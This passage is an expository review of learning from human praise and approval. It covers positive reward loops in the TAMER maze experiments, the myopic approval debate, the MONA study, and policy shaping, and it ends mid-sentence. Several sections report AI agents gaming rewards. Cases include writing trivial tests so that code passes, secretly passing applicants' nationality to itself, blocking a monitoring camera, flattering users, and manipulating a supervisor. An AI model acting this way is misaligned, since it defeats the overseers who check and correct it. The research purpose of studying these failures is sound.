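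Contrast effects also occur when people rate things that cannot improve, such as texts. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator scoring texts for subjectivity noticed that after several highly subjective texts, they gave the next ones lower scores than they otherwise might have. This is one person's impression, but the paper cites similar effects in ratings of emotion, product reviews and hate speech. At least some of what looks like a judgement of improvement may therefore come from the order in which people see things.

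Over long periods, changes in the trainer become hard to distinguish from changes in the agent. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) analysed months of scores that human reviewers had given an AI agent. One reviewer's scores rose by about 0.12 standard deviations a month, which suggests that the agent was improving. But the scores would look the same if all the reviewers had changed their standards together, so the analysis has to assume that they did not. The same uncertainty affects Cobot's falling reward and the tapering feedback in Minecraft. Researchers could separate a judgement of improvement from a contrast effect by having people watch one agent behave badly and then judge a different agent. If people were as generous to the second agent as to an agent that had improved, they would be reacting to the contrast.

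## Loops in which agents collect praise and avoid the goal

TAMER and COACH both treat approval as a judgement of a particular action, and neither plans ahead to collect more of it. Most reinforcement learning agents do plan ahead, and if such an agent treats its trainer's approval as a reward to collect, its best policy may be never to finish the task.

Suppose a robot stands three steps from a goal. Its trainer gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back, and the episode ends when the robot reaches the goal. Walking straight there returns

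1 + γ + γ²

The robot could instead step forward and back for ever, which returns

1 − 0.5γ + γ² − 0.5γ³ + … = (1 − 0.5γ) / (1 − γ²)

| Discount factor (γ) | Return from finishing | Return from stepping back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 2.89 |
| 0.99 | 2.97 | 25.4 |

With γ at 0.9, the loop returns more than reaching the goal, even though the trainer has praised every good step and punished every bad one. The robot can do better still by taking two steps forward and then going back and forth beside the goal, which returns 3.61. One step from the goal, it can take a final +1 and stop, or take −0.5 for stepping back and then earn more praise for coming forward again. In this example, stepping back returns more whenever γ is above about 0.82.

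A bigger reward at the goal can get the robot to finish, but the reward needed grows with γ. With γ at 0.9, the last step has to earn more than about 2.1. With γ at 0.99, it has to earn about 25, and with γ at 1 no reward is large enough, because the praise from the loop adds up without limit.

Knox and Stone call a loop like this a positive circuit. Whether one exists depends on how generous the trainer is as well as on which actions they prefer. If a sterner trainer gave 0.5 less for everything, a step forward would earn +0.5 and a step back −1. This trainer prefers forward steps by the same margin as before, but each round of the loop now adds up to −0.5, so the robot walks to the goal whatever γ is. Most trainers give more praise than blame at first, so their feedback is likely to create a positive circuit somewhere.

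The robot also loses its incentive to loop if reaching the goal sends it back to the start and later rewards still count, as in a continuing task. Walking the path repeatedly then earns +1 at every step, which returns 10 with γ at 0.9, while the loop still returns 2.89. The trainer's generosity no longer matters either, because adding the same amount to every reward in a continuing task doesn't change which policy is best.

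Programmers had run into similar loops in the 1990s, when they added hints to the rewards they wrote. According to Knox and Stone, nobody had linked these loops to rewards from people, or to whether a task is episodic.

### Looking for loops in real feedback

When a far-sighted agent fails to do what its trainer wants, either maximising the trainer's reward leads away from the task or the agent is bad at maximising it. Knox and Stone designed VI-TAMER, the program that controlled Kermitbot, to rule out the second explanation.

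VI-TAMER combines TAMER's reward model with value iteration, a standard planning method. The program has a map of the maze, so it knows where each move leads. It repeatedly updates the value of every cell by the rule

V(s) ← max [R̂(s, a) + γV(s′)]

R̂(s, a) is again the predicted human reward, s′ is the cell that the action leads to, and "max" means that the program uses the action with the highest total. The robot chooses its move the same way. Because the maze is small, the robot's policy is never more than a few moves behind the best one for the current reward model. So if robots with different discount factors behave differently, the cause is probably what they are maximising rather than how well they maximise it.

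Knox and Stone published the first results in 2012 in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, which described the mountain-car experiment and the episodic version of the maze. In mountain car, all 19 reward models produced the worst possible performance with γ at 1, and 18 of them also did so with γ at 0.99. The agents with γ at 1 had 4,000 episodes to learn in. They did well for a while, then quickly got worse until they no longer reached the hilltop. Knox and Stone watched five of them, and each kept repeating roughly the same circuit until time ran out.

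The reward figures also suggest that agents were looping to collect approval without reaching the top. For 16 of the 19 models, every discount factor that led to the worst possible performance also produced more predicted reward than any that led to better performance.

In the episodic maze, 42 people trained robots with one of five discount factors. Training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or made 300 moves. Success fell steadily as γ rose. The significance tests that Knox and Stone report imply these numbers of fully successful robots:

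| Discount factor (γ) | Robots that reached the water five times |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.7 | 7 of 8 |
| 0.9 | 5 of 10 |
| 1 | 1 of 7 |

Another seven people trained robots with γ at 0.99. The groups are small, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006). The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 could easily be due to chance.

Within each group, Knox and Stone found that every trainer whose robot never reached the water had a higher ratio of praise to blame than every trainer whose robot got there. The higher γ was, the lower the ratio at which robots failed. This pattern makes sense if generous trainers were creating loops, but it would be very odd if praise simply reflected good performance.

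Knox and Stone also looked for the loops directly by searching each trainer's finished reward model for a path that returned to its starting cell and earned more praise than blame along the way. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, or 83.3%. (The preview in Knox and Stone's 2014 article instead gives 86.6%, and a 2013 paper gives 66.7%, which seems to be the share of trainers who gave mostly positive reward.) Half of the trainers who gave more blame than praise overall still left a loop, since one such path anywhere in the maze is enough.

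The 83.3% is the share of robots that would have circled forever with γ at 1, not the share that did so during training. With γ at 0, the robots ignored any loops in their reward models, and all ten succeeded.

### Sending the robot back to the start

The following year, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment as a continuing task, so reaching the water no longer stopped the agent from receiving praise.

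This time 107 people took part. Robots with a discount factor γ of 0.99 did best, with 19 of 23 reaching the water five times, compared with 14 of 20 at 0.9 and 12 of 23 at 1. The differences between values below 1 were not significant. Setting γ to 1 makes little sense in a task that never ends, because any policy that earns praise regularly has an infinite return. Knox and Stone describe the result at 0.99 as the first successful case of an agent learning far-sightedly from a human trainer.

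If myopic robots can learn the route just as well, a far-sighted robot needs some other advantage. In principle, it can learn where the water is, while a myopic robot learns only which moves its trainer likes. But a trainer who gives +1 for every move along the route and −1 for every other move gives both robots the same information. Many trainers described a strategy much like this, so it was unclear whether the far-sighted robots would have learned anything extra.

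Knox and Stone tested this on the robots that had reached the water five times. In the first test, they started each robot from ten cells that were not on the shortest route, some of which it might never have visited. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, 18 of the 19 robots found the water from all ten cells within 100 moves. Robots with lower discount factors did so less often. However, the robots had seen different parts of the maze while learning, which could explain some of the difference.

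The researchers then blocked the route two cells below the water. Nine of the 19 robots with γ at 0.99 found another way. Only one of 14 did so with γ at 0.9, one of 12 with γ at 1, and none with γ below 0.9. This shows that far-sighted robots learned something about the goal that they could use when the route changed, but more than half of them still failed, which suggests that much of what their trainers had taught them was the route.

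### When the agent cannot plan for every state

VI-TAMER can update every cell because there are only 30. In a game such as Tetris, or on a real robot, the program can't go through every state. Most algorithms for large tasks focus on states the agent could reach soon. Knox and Stone built aVI-TAMER to test whether the continuing version would still help an agent that works this way. It simulates possible 40-move paths from its current cell and updates only the values of the cells on those paths.

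With γ at 0.99 and the task still continuing, this made the robots much slower to learn. On average, a robot first reached the water after 272 moves, compared with 93 for VI-TAMER. It was also much less likely to reach the water ten times in a 450-move session.

Knox and Stone suspect that the positivity bias was the cause, though by a different mechanism. Every cell starts with a value of 0. When a trainer praises the robot's early moves, the cells around it rise above 0, while distant cells stay at 0 because the program hasn't included them in its calculations. The robot therefore stays near places it has already been. The trainer can't praise moves near the water until the robot goes there, but without that praise the robot has little reason to go. Maps of the learned values support this explanation, since many distant cells were still at 0.

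aVI-TAMER also made far fewer updates between moves than VI-TAMER, typically 589 compared with 4,800. The researchers doubt that this mattered much. The number of possible journeys grows fourfold with each extra move, so even four times as many updates would have let the program search less than one move further ahead.

One possible remedy is to start every cell with a high value so that the robot explores, but it would then try many moves its trainer had already punished and would seem unable to learn. Knox and Stone thought a more modest starting value, such as an estimate of the average reward, might work, but left this for later research.

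Making the task continuing had no clear effect on the overall success of robots using aVI-TAMER, but it may have made their performance steadier. Of the robots that completed a perfect trip early on, about 37% later went back to a worse route in the continuing version, compared with 78% in the episodic version. With only 20 robots in total, this difference could be due to chance.

The mountain-car agents, which also updated mostly nearby states, gained more from the change. When Knox and Stone let them learn from the same 19 reward models in a continuing task, the agents reached the hilltop faster at every discount factor (γ) from 0.3 upwards. With γ at 0.99, they took an average of 153 fewer steps per episode, but performance was still poor with γ above 0.9.

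### Adding a way to fail

Trainers of a far-sighted robot in the episodic maze can avoid positive circuits simply by punishing everything it does. The robot then heads for the water because that is the quickest way to end the punishment. This works only if reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode.

In another experiment, Knox and Stone added a black pit that was closer than the water and sent the robot back to the start. A trainer who punished every move would now teach the robot to jump into the pit. Many real tasks can also end in failure much sooner than in success. For example, a car can crash long before it reaches its destination.

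Fifty-nine people trained robots with γ at 0.99, using either VI-TAMER or aVI-TAMER in either an episodic or a continuing task. VI-TAMER in the continuing task did best, far better than VI-TAMER in the episodic task (p < 0.0001 for reaching the water at least ten times). The pit therefore didn't change the main result. Contrary to what the researchers expected, it also didn't widen the gap between the episodic and continuing tasks for aVI-TAMER.

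In the episodic version, aVI-TAMER did better than VI-TAMER, although it is the weaker planner. Knox and Stone suggest that this was because it was worse at finding the positive circuits. If maximizing approval leads away from the task, an agent that is worse at maximizing it can be more useful. A more capable agent could therefore make the problem worse even if its trainer behaves the same way.

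### Remedies and their costs

Each way of breaking the loops has a cost for the trainer or the agent's designer.

A low discount factor is the simplest remedy, because it gives future praise too little weight to make a loop worthwhile. This helps explain why the early projects did well with such low discount factors. However, the trainer has to teach every step, and the agent can't find its way when the route changes. Knox and Stone recommended myopic learning for practical applications.

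Making the task continuing lets the agent look further ahead without the trainer doing anything differently. Knox and Stone recommended it for research into more powerful methods. It works because finishing leads to more opportunities for praise, just as a person or animal that completes one task can usually go on to earn rewards from another. But the route to the goal must still earn more praise per step than any loop. In the three-step example, forward moves average +1 and the loop averages +0.25. If a trainer cheered a robot more for spinning on the spot than for walking, the robot would keep spinning even in a continuing task.

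Trainers could also give fewer rewards along the way. If the robot in the example earned +1 only for reaching the goal and nothing for other steps forward, it could not gain reward by looping. But it would learn nothing from its trainer until it first reached the goal, which takes at least 19 correct moves in Kermitbot's maze. This also gives up the main advantage of having a person watch, since they can point out a good step long before it leads to the goal.

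The trainer could also cancel earlier praise when the agent undoes its progress. If the penalty for a step back equaled the reward for a step forward, the loop would bring no net reward. But the trainer would have to maintain this balance across the whole maze, and Knox and Stone think that avoiding every positive circuit may be "severely unnatural" for people. They also rejected a rule that would make all rewards negative, because trainers could then no longer show whether the agent had ended in success or failure.

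### Is it safer to judge single actions?

Some AI alignment researchers have been interested in myopic training for a different reason. Paul Christiano proposed building "approval-directed" agents, which estimate how highly a person would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and take the action with the highest expected rating. TAMER chooses actions in a similar way, but it predicts a quick keypress rather than a considered opinion.

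Christiano expected such an agent to fail gently. If its overseer, the person whose ratings it predicts, were too apathetic to rate actions carefully, the agent would be lazy or ineffective but would not work against people. By contrast, an agent that pursues a badly chosen goal has a reason to hide the mistake from anyone who might correct it. The drawback of relying on predicted ratings is that the agent takes only actions that look good to its overseer. In chess, it would play the moves the overseer thought were best, even if it could find better ones.

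Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, doubted that the safety benefits outweighed this drawback. A supervisor who rewards outcomes only has to recognise a good result, because the agent works out which actions led to it, but one who rates actions has to know in advance where each action leads. A person can train a Go program by rewarding it for winning, but would have to understand its moves to rate them as it plays. Similarly, a far-sighted agent that writes an email can be rewarded when the reply arrives, while a myopic agent's supervisor must judge the email before anyone has answered it.

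Ngo also pointed out that any set of approval ratings can be converted into rewards that make a far-sighted agent behave in the same way:

reward = approval of this action − γ × highest approval available next

In the three-step example with γ at 0.9, an approval of +1 for a step forward becomes a reward of 1 − 0.9, or 0.1. The reward for a step back becomes −0.5 − 0.9, or −1.4. The reward for the last step stays at +1 because nothing follows it. Each round of the loop now produces a net loss, so the far-sighted robot walks to the goal.

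Ngo took this to show that myopic training isn't inherently safer, since both kinds of training can favour the same behaviour. It also helps explain positive circuits. If trainers already consider the future when they approve of a step, as TAMER assumes, then an agent that adds up their approval counts the same future progress several times. The conversion removes this repeated counting, but that isn't enough reason to use it, because the agent can already tell from the approval which action is best and would have to work that out again after the conversion.

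Supporters of myopic training reply that how a method handles errors in the training signal matters more than how it performs when the signal is perfect. They argue that a small error in a reward for outcomes can make an extreme plan worthwhile, while a small error in approval usually makes the agent take one slightly worse action. They give the example of a program that learned to steer a racing boat in circles to collect points, and argue that a person judging its actions would not have approved of the circling. The maze results partly support this argument. The trainers unintentionally approved of moves that formed loops, but this did no visible harm to the robots with γ set to 0.

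Another dispute is about whether the supervisor may see what follows an action before rating it. Supporters say that a supervisor could watch everything an agent does and rate each action afterwards, which would require less prediction. Ngo objects that this brings back the danger that myopic training was supposed to remove. If an agent's first ten actions trick the supervisor into liking the result, the supervisor will approve of all ten, and the agent will learn to repeat the trick.

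Even a judge who rates actions in advance may be open to manipulation. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on the same debate, adapts Ngo's example of an agent that plans to write a novel containing pro-AI propaganda. Reading the propaganda may persuade the supervisor to approve the plan, but without reading it they can't judge the plan properly. If they reject whatever they can't judge, the agent will be limited to simple actions with obvious benefits. The essay also distinguishes myopic training from myopic thinking, since training an agent on immediate approval doesn't guarantee that it will care only about immediate approval.

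*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested some of these claims. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The agent maximises only the reward for its present action, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0, but that reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another AI system, so the paper did not test live training.

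In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests and for code that passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as a set that all had the same answer, and then wrote trivial code to pass them. It scored well on its own tests and badly on a better, held-out set. With MONA, the test-writing step earned no reward from the success of the code, so easy tests no longer brought it extra reward. The model scored lower on its training reward but wrote better code.

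The same contrast appeared in two other settings. In one, the model processed loan applications and could secretly pass an applicant's nationality to itself. In the other, a simple agent could block a camera monitoring it and then collect a reward twice. Approval did not have to be very accurate for MONA to work, though better foresight produced better policies. But when approval depended on the outcomes of actions, cheating over several steps could return even though the agent was myopic. This supports Ngo's objection to letting the judge see outcomes before giving approval.

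All three settings were artificial, and the researchers designed them so that cheating would take more than one step. The two with language models lasted only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent cheating within a single step. A chatbot can earn approval in one reply by agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and under MONA it still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its current action.

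Farquhar and colleagues also accept Ngo's point about the drawback. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer who rated moves in advance would probably have rejected it. An agent trained with MONA would miss good strategies of this kind along with the bad ones. For that reason, they proposed the method as preparation for much more capable AI systems and did not recommend it for those of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

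## Praise as incentive and praise as information

A far-sighted agent goes round in loops because it treats praise as something to collect. Its trainer may only have meant that a step was right. A learner that took praise as information about the step would have no reason to go back for more, because the same praise again would tell it little. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested which kind of learner people's feedback suits.

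Suppose the parents of Alex, a two-year-old, give him candy for using the toilet. He might conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that it must be right because his parents rewarded it. Either way he will probably use it again, so his behaviour doesn't show which conclusion he drew. To tell the two apart, researchers needed a task with several steps, where praise could create a positive circuit, meaning a loop of actions that earns net praise each time it is repeated.

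### Two kinds of learner

A reward-maximising learner treats feedback as a quantity to collect. Like Kermitbot, it adds up the feedback it expects after each action, discounted by γ, and takes the action with the highest total.

An action-signalling learner treats feedback as evidence about the target policy, which is the behaviour the teacher wants. It starts with a probability for each policy the teacher might have in mind and updates these by Bayes' rule:

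P(policy | feedback) ∝ P(policy) × P(f₀ | policy) × P(f₁ | policy) × …

The terms f₀, f₁ and so on are the pieces of feedback the learner has received. Each factor after the first measures how likely the teacher would be to give that piece of feedback if they wanted that policy. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the learner rescales the results to add up to 1. For each action, it then adds up the probabilities of the policies that recommend it, and takes the action with the highest total.

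In Ho and colleagues' program, feedback f runs from −1 to 1. Its likelihood is 1/(1 + e⁻²ᶠ) if the action was correct and 1/(1 + e²ᶠ) if it was wrong. The highest reward, f = 1, therefore has a likelihood of 0.88 after a correct action and 0.12 after a wrong one. Suppose a virtual dog can make three moves, each with a one-third probability of being the one its teacher wants. If it goes up and receives the highest reward, the probability that up is correct rises to 79%, and a second such reward raises it to 96%. Feedback of 0 is equally likely whether the move was correct or wrong, so it doesn't change the probabilities.

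The dog's task was to walk home across a three-by-three grid of tiles, from the bottom left corner to the house in the top right. A path ran up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles were a garden the dog had to avoid. The correct route was therefore up, up, right, right.

Suppose a teacher gives +1 for every right move, including leaving the garden, and −1 for every wrong one. An action-signalling dog soon learns the route home. A reward-maximising dog can instead walk in a loop, going up twice and right, then down twice through the garden and left to the start. Four of these six moves earn praise, so with γ = 0.9, circling forever is worth 4.1, compared with 3.4 for going home. A teacher who meant praise as an incentive would have to prevent this by praising the early steps less or punishing the wrong ones more.

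### Feedback on single moves

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited through Mechanical Turk trained a "school" of 24 virtual dogs. Each dog made a single move, and together the moves covered every possible step on the grid. After each move, the teacher set a slider between a mild electric shock (−1) and a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise marked in between. Because each dog moved only once, the feedback could not depend on its history.

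The researchers also asked the teachers which combinations of feedback a dog would prefer to no feedback at all. Of the 39 teachers, 32 thought it would accept two scoldings along with three rounds of praise. The researchers used these answers to check whether each teacher would consider a circuit worthwhile for the dog. By this measure, 36 had created at least one positive circuit. The six-move circuit through the garden earned an average of +1.20 per lap.

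Most of the teachers followed one of two strategies. Fifteen praised right moves and punished wrong ones, as in the action-signalling model. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punished any step into the garden. Neither hypothesis predicted this strategy, which the researchers call state training. They suggest these people may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. State training is a poor incentive because a dog can earn praise by walking back and forth, but it also doesn't show the dog which direction is right. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the incentive hypothesis than for the idea that people label each action right or wrong.

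Shocks and treats look more like incentives, while scolding and praise look more like messages, so mixing them on one scale might have affected the result. In a follow-up with 80 people, half used a scale with only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub and biscuit) and half used a scale with only words. Positive circuits appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people who used the physical scale and 35 of the 40 who used the verbal one.

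### A dog that improves

Teachers might praise every step at first and stop once the dog has learned the route, which would remove the circuits. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a single dog over eight "game days". They scripted the dog to improve regardless of the feedback, and it walked the route perfectly on days 6 and 7. On day 8 it walked the six-move circuit, and people still gave it an average of +0.67 for the lap.

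Another 41 people trained a dog that performed perfectly for seven days before it walked the circuit on day 12. This time the lap earned an average of only +0.19, not significantly different from 0. Right moves before the final step still earned about +0.43. The researchers point out that other circuits may still have earned a positive total, and that a teacher who wanted to remove this one could easily have made its total negative. Even so, the result weakens their case a little, because the one circuit they measured now earned little reward. The action-signalling model doesn't explain the decline either, because a right move stays right however often the dog makes it. The decline is closer to what MacGlashan and colleagues would expect, since advantage shrinks as a learner improves.

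People also rated the dog's ability after each day, and their ratings followed its true ability closely, with an average correlation of 0.95 in the shorter version. Their ratings of its day-to-day improvement were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.44. COACH relies on trainers being able to judge how well an agent usually does, and they apparently can on a grid this small.

### A learner that exploits praise

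In the last three experiments, with 180 people in each, the learners actually responded to feedback. Training lasted ten game days, and each day ended when the learner reached the goal or had made ten moves. The researchers assigned each teacher to one of six algorithms. Two were action-signalling learners that began with different assumptions about which policies were likely. The other four were reward-maximising learners, two of which learned by trial and error while two planned ahead with a map of the grid.

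The dog moved at random 20% of the time in one experiment and never in another. In the third, the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet, and teachers could only scold or praise him.

People could generally teach all six kinds of learner to stay on the path, but only the action-signalling ones consistently went on to the goal. The difference in success was significant in all three experiments (p < 0.001). Reward-maximising learners tended to stay on the path and collect praise. The planners, which were better at maximising reward, were harder to train overall than the trial-and-error learners. Similarly, when Knox and Stone added a pit to the Kermitbot maze, the weaker planner did better in the episodic version.

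Teachers kept praising the intermediate steps, and those with reward-maximising learners praised them about as much as those with action-signalling learners did. In the first of the three experiments, the planners received slightly more praise than the trial-and-error learners. These findings are compatible with the Kermitbot results, where trainers of far-sighted robots gave more blame than praise. A robot that goes in loops makes more wrong moves, so its trainer can blame it more often while still praising each right move as before.

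Ho and colleagues also ran simulated teachers to check that the task was possible. One kind gave a large reward for entering the house from the path and punished steps backwards or into the garden. It taught all six algorithms, including the action-signalling ones. People could therefore have taught any of the learners with incentives, but most did not find a way to do so.

### Other explanations

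A positive circuit misleads only a learner that looks ahead. A teacher who thinks dogs live in the moment can give a treat for every step and still intend each one as an incentive. The experiments therefore show that people's feedback doesn't suit a far-sighted reward-maximiser, but not whether people expect dogs to be far-sighted.

Teachers may also have assumed that the dog had motives of its own. A real dog might want to go indoors or get tired of walking in circles, so praise along the way would do less harm. The researchers' learners had no goal except feedback. The researchers acknowledge that other motives could change the results, as could the burden of giving feedback. Virtual treats are free, and nobody has to watch a real animal receive a shock. If feedback were more of a burden, people might give fewer rewards, which could remove some circuits without changing what people mean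 by praise.

People might instead intend praise as an incentive but be bad at designing incentives. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning create positive circuits by mistake. The last three experiments are partial evidence against this explanation, because teachers could watch the learner walk back and forth and had ten game days to try something else. But a teacher could see that the dog was stuck without realising that their own praise was the cause.

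The researchers cite other studies in which people treat rewards and punishments as messages. In studies of revenge, people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender showed that they understood why they were being punished. Learners also consider what a teacher knows. In experiments by Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others, learners who believed the teacher knew their ability took praise badly and criticism well. For example, praise for an easy task can suggest that the teacher expected little. The action-signalling model leaves out this reasoning about the teacher, though Ho and colleagues think they could add it.

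The two uses of praise can also overlap. Few people would use an electric shock to tell a learner it had done well, so what feedback communicates seems to depend partly on how it feels. These experiments tested only teachers, so they don't show whether real children and dogs treat praise as a message or as a reward.

### Why people might learn differently from people

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues argued in an earlier theoretical paper, *Social is special* (2017), that learners do better if they treat feedback from a teacher differently from other rewards. Their argument depends on the difference between reward and value: honey is rewarding in itself, while opening a honey jar is valuable because it leads to honey. They propose that a learner should treat praise as information that an action is valuable, which they call value feedback, rather than as a reward in itself.

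One advantage is that the lesson can outlast the praise. Suppose a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to earn praise, she will gradually stop once he is no longer there. If she takes the praise to mean that sharing leads to something good, she has no reason to change her mind when the praise ends. She may then discover the benefit, such as lasting friendships, for herself.

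Value feedback also lets a learner draw conclusions about actions that nobody has judged. Suppose a mother scolds a toddler for climbing onto a chair, from which he could reach the kitchen counter and a knife. If he works out what she is worried about, he can conclude that climbing onto the counter and playing with the knife are bad too. If he learns only that climbing onto the chair gets him scolded, he might look for another way onto the counter.

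The paper proposes that learners can go further and adopt a teacher's tastes, a process it calls reward update. The daughter may come to enjoy sharing for its own sake. This would be risky if people could acquire tastes from anyone, since a bad taste can harm them. It could still benefit a child who copies adults who are healthy, or who copies parents who care about the child's interests.

Some evidence suggests that rewarded behaviour lasts. In a 2011 study by Cooke and colleagues, children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. Three months after the rewards had stopped, they were still eating more of it than children who had only been offered it. The habit lasted as well with stickers as with praise, so the effect may not depend on how children understand praise. Under Byrnes's theory, behaviour could also last because imagined approval keeps rewarding a child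 after the parent has left. *Social is special* itself describes the evidence for its proposed mechanisms as circumstantial, because most of it comes from research on imitation and demonstration.

Other animals learn readily from rewards and punishments, so biologists expected them to teach their young this way, but have found few clear cases. In one study, macaque mothers puckered their lips at their infants, apparently to encourage them to walk. The infants who received this signal walked significantly more than the others in only one of 12 weeks. The paper suggests that teaching by approval is rare because it works well only when the learner can infer what the teacher intends, which people do unusually well. It also acknowledges that such teaching may be hard to detect in the wild.

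The paper also argues that people can train a machine to maximise praise only if the machine is short-sighted. That claim is too strong, since most of Knox and Stone's far-sighted robots learned to reach the water in the continuing version of the maze.

### Policy shaping

Some researchers have built the informational reading of praise into their algorithms. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced a program called Advise, which treats each piece of feedback as a label saying that an action was right or wrong. It assumes that each label is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is

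C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C at 0.8, one "right" label makes this probability 80%, and three make it 98%. With C at 0.55, three such labels raise it only to 65%. At 0.5 the trainer is guessing, and the labels have no effect.

Advise also learns from the task's own reward, such as the score in a game. For each action, it multiplies the probability that the action is best based on the reward by the same probability based on the labels, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose left has a 60% chance of being the best move and right has 40% based on the score so far, but 20% and 80% based on the labels. The products are 0.12 and 0.32, so the agent goes right with a probability of 73%. As the agent gains experience, the score can outweigh a few mistaken labels.

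Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two video games, Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program playing the trainer. They compared it with three methods that first convert feedback into rewards. In the results below, 0 means that the trainer made no difference over 300 games, and 1 is the highest possible score:

| Method | Pac-Man, perfect feedback | Frogger, perfect feedback | Pac-Man, moderate feedback | Frogger, moderate feedback |
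|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

"Perfect" feedback was always correct and came after every move. "Moderate" feedback came after half the moves and was correct 80% of the time. Advise was clearly best with perfect feedback, but two of the other methods beat it in Pac-Man with moderate feedback. Advise also needed less tuning. In a larger version of Frogger it still sped up learning, while the other methods made almost no difference until they were retuned. Reward shaping, which adds the feedback to the game's score, sometimes left the agent in an endless loop when feedback was rare or wrong.

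Advise never adds up expected future labels, so the agent has no incentive to repeat a loop of actions to collect them. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that counting labels turns them into values. This is true only in the sense that Δ is a number.

Advise makes strong assumptions about the trainer. It needs an estimate of C, and if the estimate is far too low, the feedback is almost useless. It assumes that the trainer has only one best action in mind for each state, and that the program can match each label to the action it refers to. It also treats the trainer's mistakes as random, but people may repeat the same mistake whenever a situation recurs. Like TAMER, it has no way to represent a trainer whose standards rise as the agent improves.

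Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tested the method with 26 volunteers, who judged recordings of Pac-Man games by pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. An agent then used these judgements while it learned to play. Its average scores over 1,000 games on two boards were:

| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
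| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| Volunteers | 462 | 413 |

The volunteers did better than the simulated trainer because the simulation covered only one way to win and marked other good moves as bad. But the volunteers were judging recordings, so the study doesn't show how the method works when trainers watch an agent change in response to their feedback.

### What a trainer's silence means

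The volunteers gave no feedback on about 30% of the moves. TAMER ignores silence, and COACH treats it as a sign that the action was about as good as usual. In 2014, Robert Loftin and colleagues found that people use different strategies for giving rewards and punishments, and designed learners that account for these strategies, so that even silence can be informative.

Suppose a trainer rewards 90% of right moves but punishes only 20% of wrong ones. This trainer is silent after 10% of right moves and 80% of wrong ones. If right and wrong moves are equally common, a move followed by silence has only an 11% chance of being right. For a trainer who punishes 90% of wrong moves and rewards 20% of right ones, the chance is 89%. A learner that knows the trainer's habits can therefore learn from moves that received no feedback, but one that misjudges them may learn the opposite of what the trainer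 meant.

Cederborg and colleagues tried both readings of silence on the same judgements. The agent learned faster when the program counted silence as approval, even when the researchers had told volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. People may tend to stay silent when things are going well, but the result could also be due to the quality of the recorded moves. They were better than random, so a program that labelled them all as good also did better than one that labelled them all as bad. If the recordings had been of a beginner, treating silence as approval might have been harmful.

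### Learning from several trainers

Advise needs its trainer's reliability as an input and can learn from only one trainer. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extended it to several trainers, estimating each one's reliability during learning. The program compares each trainer's labels with the other trainers' labels and with what it has learned from the task's own reward. If it estimates that a trainer is wrong more often than right, it can treat that trainer's label of "wrong" as evidence that the move was good.

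At the end of an episode, the program also selects the moves in which it has the least confidence for the trainers to judge. This makes better use of the trainers' time, but they no longer respond while the agent is acting.

Erskine and colleagues tested the program with four simulated trainers, whose labels were correct 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. One task was to control blood sugar in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. For a virtual adult, blood sugar was in the healthy range 61% of the time during training without feedback, 80% with feedback on randomly chosen moves, and 89% when the program chose which moves got feedback. The method also helped with a virtual child and a virtual adolescent. In a taxi game with many good routes, letting the program choose made almost no difference.

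In a separate test on Pac-Man, estimating the trainer's reliability protected the agent when the trainer was less reliable than assumed. But when the agent was given the trainer's true reliability, using that figure worked better than estimating it.

The trainers were all simulated and made random mistakes, but people often share habits, such as praising more than they blame. If several trainers praised a poor move to encourage the agent, the program could wrongly rate them as reliable because they agreed.

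## Offline preference training and feedback from users

Live training requires a person to watch the agent for as long as it is learning. This is practical for a maze or a bowling game, but a chatbot produces far more replies during training than people could read, so developers usually rely on offline preference training.

### From a comparison to a policy

The process starts from people's choices between pairs of outputs, such as two replies to the same question. The reward model r gives every output a score, and developers fit these scores so that they predict the choices by the formula

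P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the two scores are equal, the model predicts that people will choose A half the time. The prediction rises to 73% if A's score is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3.

Suppose the reward model gives reply A a score of 1 and reply B a score of 2. It therefore predicts only a 27% chance that a person will choose A. If the person does choose A, the fitting program raises A's score and lowers B's by

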